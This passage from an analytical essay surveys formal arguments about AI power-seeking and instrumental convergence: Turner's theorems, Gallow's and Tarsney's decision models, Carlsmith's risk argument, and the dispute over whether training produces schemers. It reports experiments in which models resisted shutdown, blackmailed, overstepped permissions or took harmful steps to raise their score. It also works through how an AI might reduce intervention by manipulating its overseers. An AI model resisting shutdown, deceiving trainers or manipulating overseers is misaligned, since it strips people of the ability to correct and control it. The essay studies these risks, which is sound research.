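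The commenter is right about the theory. None of the theorems implies that an agent has a general wish to survive. The version in which shutdown comes after the task fits the theorems well, because an agent with nothing left to gain has no reason to stay on. Making shutdown the top priority changes the agent's goal, and complying is the best choice under the new goal. The experiments are evidence against a survival instinct, which people often read into such results, but they do not affect Omohundro's argument.

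They also show something close to the premise of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. Changing the instructions moves the models from resisting shutdown to accepting it, so the prompt can retarget them to some extent. But the theorem's conclusion depends on a count, which two or three instructions about one list of math problems can't provide.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts we can infer that models would resist when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. The study used a single task, math problems on which nothing harmful depended, and once the models had instructions to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from its resistance rates. The July incidents somewhat weaken the point about harm, because at least one model continued after learning that its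 target was a real person.

### Power-seeking without a workable plan

The usual argument assumes that an agent seeks power because power helps it achieve its goal. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) calls this rational power-seeking and contrasts it with a misguided kind, in which a model carries out dangerous steps of a plan that has no plausible chance of success.

Suppose an agent can finish its job for a certain reward of 1, or give up the job and try to take over its company's computers. A successful takeover is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If attempts succeed one time in a thousand, trying is worth 0.01 on average, so an optimal agent does its job. An imperfect agent might attempt the takeover because it wrongly puts its chances at one in five, which would make the attempt seem worth 2. It might also know the odds and try anyway because it values control for its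 own sake.

Taylor expects these faults to occur together. Models are already very good at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a computer, but poor at judging whether such a step contributes to a larger plan. Such an agent could do serious damage in the first stage of a takeover attempt that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive before the one from rational power-seeking, and recommends more work on limiting the options open to AI systems.

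A model's tendency to seek power could come from the character it adopts, as in the blackmail scenario, or from reinforcement learning. Many useful tasks involve getting access, money or permissions. If training repeatedly rewards a model for getting these, it may strengthen the model's tendency to seek them even when the current task doesn't require them. The agent that hoarded keys in Langosco and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale example.

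The theorems about optimal policies exclude misguided power-seeking by definition. Turner and Tadepalli's result allows for mistakes, but a model that acquires access under every instruction would satisfy their definition only trivially, like the earlier example of a rule that always jumps. Such a model would acquire access even if few goals favored power.

Evidence for such a habit in language models is thin. Anthropic's reward-seeking model took harmful steps when they could raise its score and otherwise seemed to avoid them, which suggests a narrow instrumental motive. The AISI agents that overstepped when they could have solved the task properly might have had the habit, or might just have found the unauthorized route easier. A test could distinguish these explanations by offering a model power that can't help it do its task. The last version of Google DeepMind's test did this for survival.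 It requested shutdown after the work was done, and all three models accepted.

If such a trait appears, the next step is to find out what in training produced it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Applying this method to versions of a model saved during training, like those in the OLMo study, could show whether rewards for completing tasks also reinforce the pursuit of access for its own sake.

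## Philosophers' models of instrumental convergence

In Turner's theorems, a goal is a sum of rewards that an agent collects over time. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney instead use decision theory, where a goal assigns a utility to each possible outcome and the agent takes the action with the highest expected (average) utility.

### A single choice

Gallow assigns utilities to "worlds", descriptions of how things might go that include what the agent chose. He draws each world's utility at random, independently of the others. Every world has the same average utility, and a utility is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.

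In any one-off decision, an agent with random utilities is then as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse. If every utility is flipped around the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below, the agent's preference between any two actions reverses. The flipped utilities are just as probable as the original ones, so the agent has an even chance, for example, of preferring seizing a power station to tending a garden.

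This is consistent with the four-state map, even though going right was best there for a farsighted robot under two thirds of reward functions. After going right, the robot still gets to pick the better room, so the consequences of going right aren't fixed. If it had to commit to a room in advance, Off, Room A and Room B would each be best a third of the time, and in any pair, each would be equally likely to be the better one. Flipping the rewards doesn't always reverse the preference for going right, since the robot can then pick the other room.

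With three or more actions, one can be more likely than another to be the best overall, even if in every pair each action is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow proves this for utilities drawn from a bell curve. It happens because the expected utility of an uncertain action is an average over several worlds, and averages are less often extreme. Suppose two actions each lead to one known world and a third is a coin toss between two other worlds. The coin toss is best about 30% of the time and each certain action about 35%. Spreading the uncertain action over more worlds lowers the chance that it is best toward 25%, the minimum for any of three actions. With n actions, the minimum is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

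An agent with random desires is therefore somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Gallow doubts that this favors the goals on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that improves its own thinking may not know what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

### Choices over time

The effects can be larger when one choice leads to others. In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", an agent can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. As in the corridor with ten doors, most agents pass up the first chance. With five prizes and utilities drawn independently from the same distribution, 80% of agents wait on the first day.

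Gallow finds this tendency under both of the main theories of planning. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that. The two can behave quite differently. In one of his examples, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact, because knowing it would later lead the agent to make a choice it now wants to avoid.

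A similar calculation supports Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. Three worlds are possible: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If each is equally likely to be best, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow claims only that the figure is above half. With ten later options, the figure would be ten elevenths, because an agent with new desires would no longer choose among the ten by its present standards.

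*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This doesn't undermine the two-thirds figure, because the agent in that example decides before any change in its desires, and expected utility theory has it judge later outcomes by the desires it has when it decides. The objection is more relevant to agents whose goals drift without any such decision.

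A tendency to keep more choices also differs from a tendency to stay alive. Gallow illustrates this with an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again.

Suppose there are at most two rounds of roulette. The agent can stay safe, play once and then stop, or play twice. Two of these three plans begin with roulette. If the utility of every possible ending is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the agent plays in the first round about 64% of the time. This is slightly less than two thirds because the plans that involve roulette leave more to chance.

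The result assumes that being alive after no rounds, one round and two rounds are three separate outcomes, and that dying is no worse on average than living. An agent that cared only about whether it lived or died would play half the time. So the 64% comes from counting outcomes, as the split between Dreamland and the rooms did.

### Are the biases weak?

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. One reason is that an outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either.

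He also doubts that the biases favor getting rid of humanity. An attempt might leave a great deal to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded. A future without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other decision-makers keep creating new decisions. People might also threaten an agent's goals in some ways while helping it achieve them in others.

The second reason is stronger than the first. The biases aren't always small within the model, as the 80% who wait for a better prize show. But the model doesn't link the choice that keeps more options open to the choice that harms people. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often the two choices are the same.

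One could also reject the distribution from which Gallow draws desires. In reply to commenters, he said that his account of rationality was standard, and that anyone who disliked his distribution should say which one they would use to show that power-seeking is likely. This is a fair demand of anyone who says that most agents would seek power. But it does not settle whether real systems' desires resemble random draws, which Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument.

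### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney uses finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. At any point, each plan for the agent's later choices produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

He assumes less about goals than Gallow does. He assumes that every rearrangement of a set of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. These assumptions allow high utilities to be much rarer than low ones, or the reverse.

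Tarsney then considers an agent choosing between two positions, one of which ranks above the other in power. He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. He tests four ways to rank positions:

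| When one position has more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | strict |
| It offers all the other's lotteries and every small change to them | absolute |
| After relabeling the outcomes, it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | weak |
| After relabeling the outcomes, it offers all the other's lotteries and every small change to them | strict |

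The second row is the most demanding. Suppose that in one position, three outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does. In another, the agent can choose one outcome to have a probability of 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers the second position, because it can move probability from outcomes it likes less to ones it likes more. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an agent, the first position is worth 0.5 and the second 0.85, so the agent would accept up to a 41% risk of ending up with the worst outcome instead to reach the second position.

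The third row resembles Turner's use of copies, and Tarsney names Turner's work as the closest precedent for his own. In this case, the extra lotteries may not make an agent more likely to choose the stronger position. In Tarsney's counterexample, one outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so only the other two affect the choice. The weaker position gives the first of these a higher probability than any lottery in the stronger position does, while the stronger position offers two lotteries that favor the second. An agent chooses the weaker position if it prefers the first outcome and the stronger one if it prefers the second, so the two choices are equally likely.

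Gallow had objected that results like these can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that agents may give up other things or take risks to gain power, as in the 41% example, and that they cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list.

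Free information is one of these goals. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so information never removes a lottery from its options and may add some. Tarsney concedes, however, that real choices usually involve giving something up, so few offer one position that includes everything available in another.

### Positions without a ranking

One might hope for a single measure of power that ranks every pair of positions and predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists under his assumptions. His example works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four, the agent chooses between two positions:

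- Protection: it rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- Promotion: it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each.

| The agent's utilities | Value of protection | Value of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses protection because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses promotion because it wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all agents to be of either kind, so neither position can count as more powerful if "more powerful" is supposed to predict which one agents choose.

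Under Gallow's conditions, with all four utilities drawn from the same distribution, the odds are exactly even. Flipping the utilities turns agents that are easy to please into agents that are hard to please, and he treats the two kinds as equally likely. His model yields an answer here only because he assumes more about goals.

### Absolute power

Prediction becomes easier if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, would value another position more. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Absolute power needn't come at anyone's expense. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the topping.

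Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on gaining such power, and says the most interesting case is one where success is unlikely and failure would leave the agent much worse off. We can work out a simple version. Suppose there are so many outcomes that the best one has a utility of almost exactly 1 for the agent. The agent can keep a safe outcome, whose utility is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, or try to gain absolute power.

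| Chance of success | Share of agents that try if failure is worth 0 | Share that try if failure is worth another random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

When failure has utility 0, the agent tries to gain absolute power if the chance of success is greater than the utility of the safe outcome. When failure is another random outcome, more than half of agents try even if success is unlikely, because failure is no worse on average than the safe outcome. To predict behavior, we therefore need to know how bad failure would be by the agent's own standards, not only that absolute power is attractive.

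Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or pursuing it has very large downsides. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life.

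### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's thesis implies that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. A natural reading of "promote" is "make more likely to be achieved", but this leaves the baseline for comparison unspecified.

Comparing a goal's probability after an action with its probability just before gives strange results. Suppose a lecturer has a 95% chance of tenure if she publishes regularly, 75% if she publishes occasionally and almost none if she never publishes. Because she will probably publish regularly, her chance of tenure is now about 91%. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75%, so by this test it works against her goal, although it is far better than never publishing. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes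 a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative.

The argument that instrumental convergence is dangerous has to show that extreme resources are better than moderate ones. Extreme resources are more useful than none for almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. For many goals, extreme resources are no better than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop does as well with one dollar as with a million.

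Sharadin considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. This account doesn't help Bostrom either, since an extra dollar in the bank doesn't bring the world closer to one in which the person has gum.

Some goals are open-ended. For example, an agent calculating digits of pi could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this, and that having more resources is different from trying to get them. Trying for extreme resources is harder than trying for moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

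This objection is effective against the informal thesis. It does less damage to the formal models, which already compare specific actions and, in Gallow's and Tarsney's case, include the chance of failure. But anyone applying these models to resources still has to establish that most outcomes require the larger sum, because Turner's conjecture about resources depends on it, and the gum buyer's outcome doesn't require the larger sum.

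### Comparing the three models

The models differ mainly in what a goal assigns numbers to and in which goals they treat alike.

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a number | states, at every time step | worlds, including the agent's choices | final outcomes |
| Which goals count equally | rearrangements of the same rewards | goals with high and low utilities flipped and, in some results, rearrangements | rearrangements of the same utilities |
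| What the agent faces | a process that can go on forever | one decision or a sequence | a finite decision tree |

The three models give the same result for a simple fork like the one on the four-state map. Going right is best two thirds of the time if the agent is farsighted, the utilities never tie, and each of the three lasting outcomes is equally likely to be best. Opinions differ on how important this fraction is. Turner and colleagues describe it as a result about "most" reward functions, Gallow as a bias, and Tarsney as part of a "grain of truth".

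The disagreement about survival is also partly of this kind. Tarsney argues that by doing nothing, a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death, so survival makes those outcomes available and others too. In Gallow's model, a world where the agent is dead is different from one where it is alive but idle, so the agent might prefer death.

Suppose a living agent can stay idle, do *a* or do *b*, and the utilities of the outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If death counts as the same outcome as idleness, survival is better for two thirds of agents and equally good for the rest. If death is a separate outcome, survival is better for three quarters and worse for one quarter. Most agents choose to survive in both cases, but Gallow denies a general bias toward survival because in other decisions, such as the roulette game, the safer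 option leaves fewer choices. None of the three models settles the dispute over which kind of decision real agents will face.

The three approaches give different answers about gambles. For a choice between one certain outcome and a coin toss between two others, Gallow's conditions imply even odds. Under the other two approaches, the answer depends on the goals. Two thirds of the rearrangements favor the coin toss if one of the three outcomes is good and the others are worthless, while two thirds favor the certain outcome if one is bad and the others are equally good.

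### An incentive without a distribution

*The Veto Variable* offers a reply to Gallow that avoids the question of how to draw goals. It considers an agent that needs time to achieve its goal, while people are able to stop it or change the goal. Let X be how much of the goal the agent would achieve without interference, v the probability that people intervene, and L the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

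X − vL

If L is positive and nothing else changes, a lower v is better for the agent whatever its goal is, and calculating the benefit doesn't involve a distribution over goals. For example, with X = 100, L = 80 and v = 10%, the agent's expected value is 92, and halving v raises it to 96.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper itself calls the claim "nearly analytic". The claim covers only agents that regard intervention as pure loss. An agent may want more oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes, or if it is unsure of its goal and treats being switched off as useful evidence about that goal. An agent whose goal is to shut down loses nothing when people switch it off.

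The formula also doesn't determine what the agent will do. The agent might accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or try to remove them. If it removed people, it would lose whatever they supply, such as electricity and repairs. In the example, if those supplies account for 30 of the 100, removing everyone would leave the agent with 70, less than the 92 it had.

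So the attempt derives a conditional incentive, but it doesn't answer Gallow's main point. Like the billionaire's wealth in his example, a lower chance of intervention may be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Estimating how many agents would pursue it requires knowing which goals they are likely to have and what they would give up by choosing each option. *The Veto Variable* concedes that showing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what agents will do.

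Its more original argument concerns agents that value human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to wipe people out, but it might still manipulate the few who can switch it off. Suppose an AI's goal is the total welfare of a community of 10,000 people, 200 of whom oversee the AI. If everyone is equally well off, destroying all the welfare of the 200 would lower the total by only 2%. If the AI expected avoiding interference to raise the total by more than that, it would manipulate them. This wouldn't follow if the goal ruled out manipulation or gave weight to people's control over the AI, or if the AI expected its overseers' corrections to be valuable enough.

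The paper also reports a test of whether language models reach the basic conclusion from the premises alone. In the first round, three of eight models did not infer that the agent had a reason to reduce the chance of intervention, because the prompt described people's power to intervene as outside the agent's control. Their answers were reasonable, since an agent has a reason to act on the risk only if some available action would reduce it. A revised prompt separated people's ability to intervene from their willingness to do so, and 60 of 79 answers to it drew the inference.

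## How far the theorems support the case for AI risk

A theorem about reward functions can support a claim about AI risk only as part of a longer argument. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reviews two influential arguments for AI risk. One, the Problem of Power-Seeking, is that under certain assumptions advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways while pursuing their goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out such an argument premise by premise, so we can check which premises a theorem might support.

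### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and assumes the earlier ones are true. The labels are Thorstad's.

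| Premise | What it claims | What the theorems could add |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | nothing |
| Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build them | nothing |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | a reason to expect that many flawed goals favor power |
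| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | the same reason, plus a prediction about unfamiliar situations |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | a reason why people might fail to switch the systems off |
| Catastrophe | That loss will destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had | nothing |

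In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, and put the overall risk at about 5%, which implies a joint probability of about 24% for the other three. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. If we hold his other 2021 figures fixed, even a proof of Alignment Difficulty, the third premise, would raise the total only from 5% to 12.5%. In practice, anything that convinced him of Alignment Difficulty would probably also make Power-Seeking seem more likely to him.

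Carlsmith hardly relies on the theorems. He cites Turner's work in two footnotes and says he wants to avoid depending on models of agents that maximize a utility function. His version of instrumental convergence is also about systems that already misbehave because they are planning in pursuit of a flawed objective, not about most goals. He claims that we should expect such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

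Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid might plan cleverly to send electricity to only one of two towns without considering plans that involve gaining power for itself. Training might produce such systems, since it will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can see. But he thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is able to recognize.

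He also responds to those who, like Gallow, point out that most of us don't try to become billionaires. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too low for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. So how much power an agent seeks depends on how easily it can get it, and a very capable system might get it easily. The theorems can't help estimate how easy it would be, because that depends on the world and on the system's abilities.

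Carlsmith's main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents trained by OpenAI. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock away ramps of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get past the hiders' defenses. This is a clear case of agents controlling a resource to deny it to opponents, which the theorems about a single agent don't cover. But it involves one pair of opposed goals, in a world that seems designed to test whether agents would learn to use tools.

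### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad argues that the case for risk needs more than what he calls Goal Realization (power is useful for many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue it). It also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. To illustrate the difference, he says that he hopes to be paid every month but would not want to rule the world even if he could.

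People often argue for the third claim by saying that we will probably build misaligned systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from ours. Thorstad replies that the size of the difference matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should fear it. He says misalignment would be serious enough if an agent gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or if it valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed everything we would lose.

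How misaligned an agent must be to take control of the world depends on how much the extra power would help it achieve its goal. Suppose control would let an agent achieve 12 units of its goal instead of 10, and a well-designed agent would count disempowering people as a loss of 1,000 units. The agent takes control only if it gives that loss less than 0.2% of its proper weight. But if its goal is open-ended and control would bring it another 5,000 units, it takes control even if it gives the loss its full weight.

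Thorstad doubts that modern systems will go this badly wrong. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer instructed only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the machines in older thought experiments, but weaker evidence about what they will do. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a model often called attacks harmful when asked but still carried them out.

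Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove something about the wrong step in the argument, a problem he calls premise shifting. If a machine were trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't stop it, which supports Disempowerment. But that resistance doesn't explain why the machine would want to disempower us. POWER, in Turner's sense, is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want more of it to save the whales.

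He is right that the theorems don't show that an agent would wish to disempower anyone, though an agent trying to save the whales might still be dangerous if people stood in its way. But the two premises overlap more than he suggests, because Carlsmith counts resisting shutdown as a form of power-seeking. If designers want a system to accept shutdown and it refuses because of its goals, it is seeking power in an unintended way. The theorems therefore bear on Power-Seeking as well, though not on whether the damage would be large or would spread.

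### What permuted goals tell us about one agent

A third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from the behavior of agents with permuted versions of that goal. Thorstad thinks the most natural way to connect the two is to say that an agent that accepts shutdown was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted goals, most of which favor staying on.

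He tests this on his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only six of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions make helping the best choice. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of growing up to prefer a crime. His values came from a process that strongly favors some arrangements over others, and adding more crimes hardly changes how likely he is to prefer helping.

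To turn the count into a probability, we have to specify how likely each arrangement is, and the theorems don't do this. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does take training into account, but only by assuming that all training-compatible goals are equally likely.

The example works because we know a lot about how people turn out, whereas we know much less about the values that training gives to a system more capable than its designers. Carlsmith also suggests that people rarely consider murder partly because it seldom serves their aims, and he expects them to consider it more often in violent places where it does. If so, we shouldn't assume that an AI that behaves well now would still do so if it could gain much more by behaving badly.

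Thorstad (2024) made a similar complaint in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique. He argued that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers should use some judgment. He also thought it odd to use methods too simple to describe human thought to model machines wise enough to overpower humanity. This second complaint has less force, because an agent following an optimal policy can have perfect knowledge of ethics and still ignore it unless following it earns more reward. Thorstad accepts that one could argue that such machines would lack moral motivation, but says that nobody should simply assume it.

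### Turner's change of mind

Turner has become a critic of how people use his theorems. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. In the essay's example, a reward optimizer would reliably choose reward over eating a pizza if it could have only one. Turner expects trained agents not to choose this way, even if every reward they received was for eating pizza.

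In the simplest form of REINFORCE, the algorithm makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, so a reward of 10 changes the network ten times as much as a reward of 1. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent reward or have it as a goal. In 2023 Turner added that the essay is about algorithms of this type, which include PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. For example, some algorithms learn to predict rewards, then plan by choosing actions according to the reward they predict.

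None of this affects the proofs, but it limits what they imply about trained agents. Turner and colleagues count reward functions according to what their optimal policies do. If a reward function isn't the trained agent's goal, a result that holds for most reward functions need not hold for most of the goals agents might have. Turner now warns readers of his original post on the theorems that it mistakenly treats reward functions as if they specified goals.

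Turner also regrets having studied optimal policies. In an online discussion soon after the first version of the work, a critic told him that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex. The critic added that the optimal human would be born already knowing an enormous amount, which tells us nothing about real people. Turner answered that one should start with a simple model and then add the differences that matter. He said he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Years later, Turner added a note saying that the critic had been right and that failing to listen was "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful.

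In 2024 Alex Turner wrote that thinking of agents as reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He joked that two of his papers were irrelevant counting arguments. He still thinks the theorems are interesting for what they imply about agents that plan in terms of their own concepts using an internal utility function. Whether trained networks work this way is an open question.

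In the piece describing his change of mind, Turner said he was still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about misuse by states, and about competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines. He was arguing against the idea that ordinary language models, trained on text and lightly adjusted with human feedback, would develop hidden plans of their own. He explicitly excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously.

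### The dispute over counting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a related argument from one of Carlsmith's later reports about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument is that a system with almost any long-term goal might scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible non-schemers that do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

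Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would have one chance in 19,999 of solving any new problem, because there are 19,999 possible answers. Real networks do far better, even though bad ones are possible. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. In one case, networks like these lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new cases right.

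Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that the parody should count the programs that implement each function, not the functions themselves, because many more programs implement a simple function. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long. A function that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits that can be anything, so 32,768 programs implement it. If a function takes 18 bits, only four programs implement it. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will find simple patterns, as they do.

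This makes counting a defensible method, but it doesn't help the power-seeking theorems much. The theorems give every permutation of a reward function the same weight, and a permuted goal may take a much longer program than the original. Hubinger also accepts that nobody understands the space of possible networks well enough to carry out the right count.

Carlsmith defended a more modest use of counting. If all we know is that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Learning that he once chose golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses shouldn't change our minds much. But evidence that he loves Mexican food should. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favors could likewise quickly outweigh the count.

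Another participant in the debate argued that scheming differs from failing to learn addition. A network that has learned the wrong function may get training problems wrong, and training can then correct it. A capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its real goal is, so its training behavior doesn't reveal that goal. This reply assumes that the system can already plan and understand its situation while training is still shaping its goals. The participant conceded that without these abilities, counting provides negligible evidence.

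*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how the chord is chosen. The theorems have the same problem. For the machine with five screens, shutdown was best for half of the goals over action sequences but only a fifth of the goals over screens.

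A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author replied that most DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would presumably produce a blob of brain tissue, yet the clever animals we know of usually have legs, because evolution selected for legs. The question is then how hard it is to set up a training process that selects for leaving people alone, which the author doesn't claim to know. Both agreed that counting goals provides some evidence, and that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

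That conclusion seems fairer than Belrose and Pope's. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting one argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low. Another commenter pointed out that designers' mistakes might also lead training to reward deception directly.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that even a network with an internal objective would pursue it coherently, which is relevant to what Turner still believes. In their example, a hospital's system has a language model propose plans for an operation, and picks the plan that an internal classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considers far more plans, they expect it to choose one that merely fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than one that involves blackmailing the hospital. Their prediction is plausible for a classifier trained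 on past medical plans, but less clearly true of a system trained on whether its plans succeed, since that training would penalize plans that only look good.

### The case for the defense

Defenders of the theorems can accept most of these points and still treat the results as a reason for caution. Turner once compared the situation to a formal argument suggesting that most random strings, if you typed them, would make your computer explode and kill you. You would stop typing until you understood what causes the explosions, even if you were typing your thesis rather than a random string. Similarly, a designer who learns that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in some environment should have to explain why their system is an exception.

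Thorstad instead puts the burden of proof on those who assert Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks such a strong claim needs an argument strong enough to justify the attention that governments and donors now give to existential risk. The two demands are compatible because they concern different decisions. A company that wants to deploy a system should have evidence that the system will accept shutdown, even if nobody can prove that it would resist. Someone who gives a probability of catastrophe needs evidence for that number, and the theorems don't provide a probability.

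The defense is stronger if training favors long-term goals. Companies want agents that can complete long projects, and such agents have to give weight to distant results. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value. At 0.999 it counts for 95%, which brings the agent much closer to the farsighted ones for which avoiding shutdown is most often optimal. But an agent can work on a long project without having goals that extend past its end. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, for example, broke rules to raise its score but showed no sign of having goals beyond the current episode.

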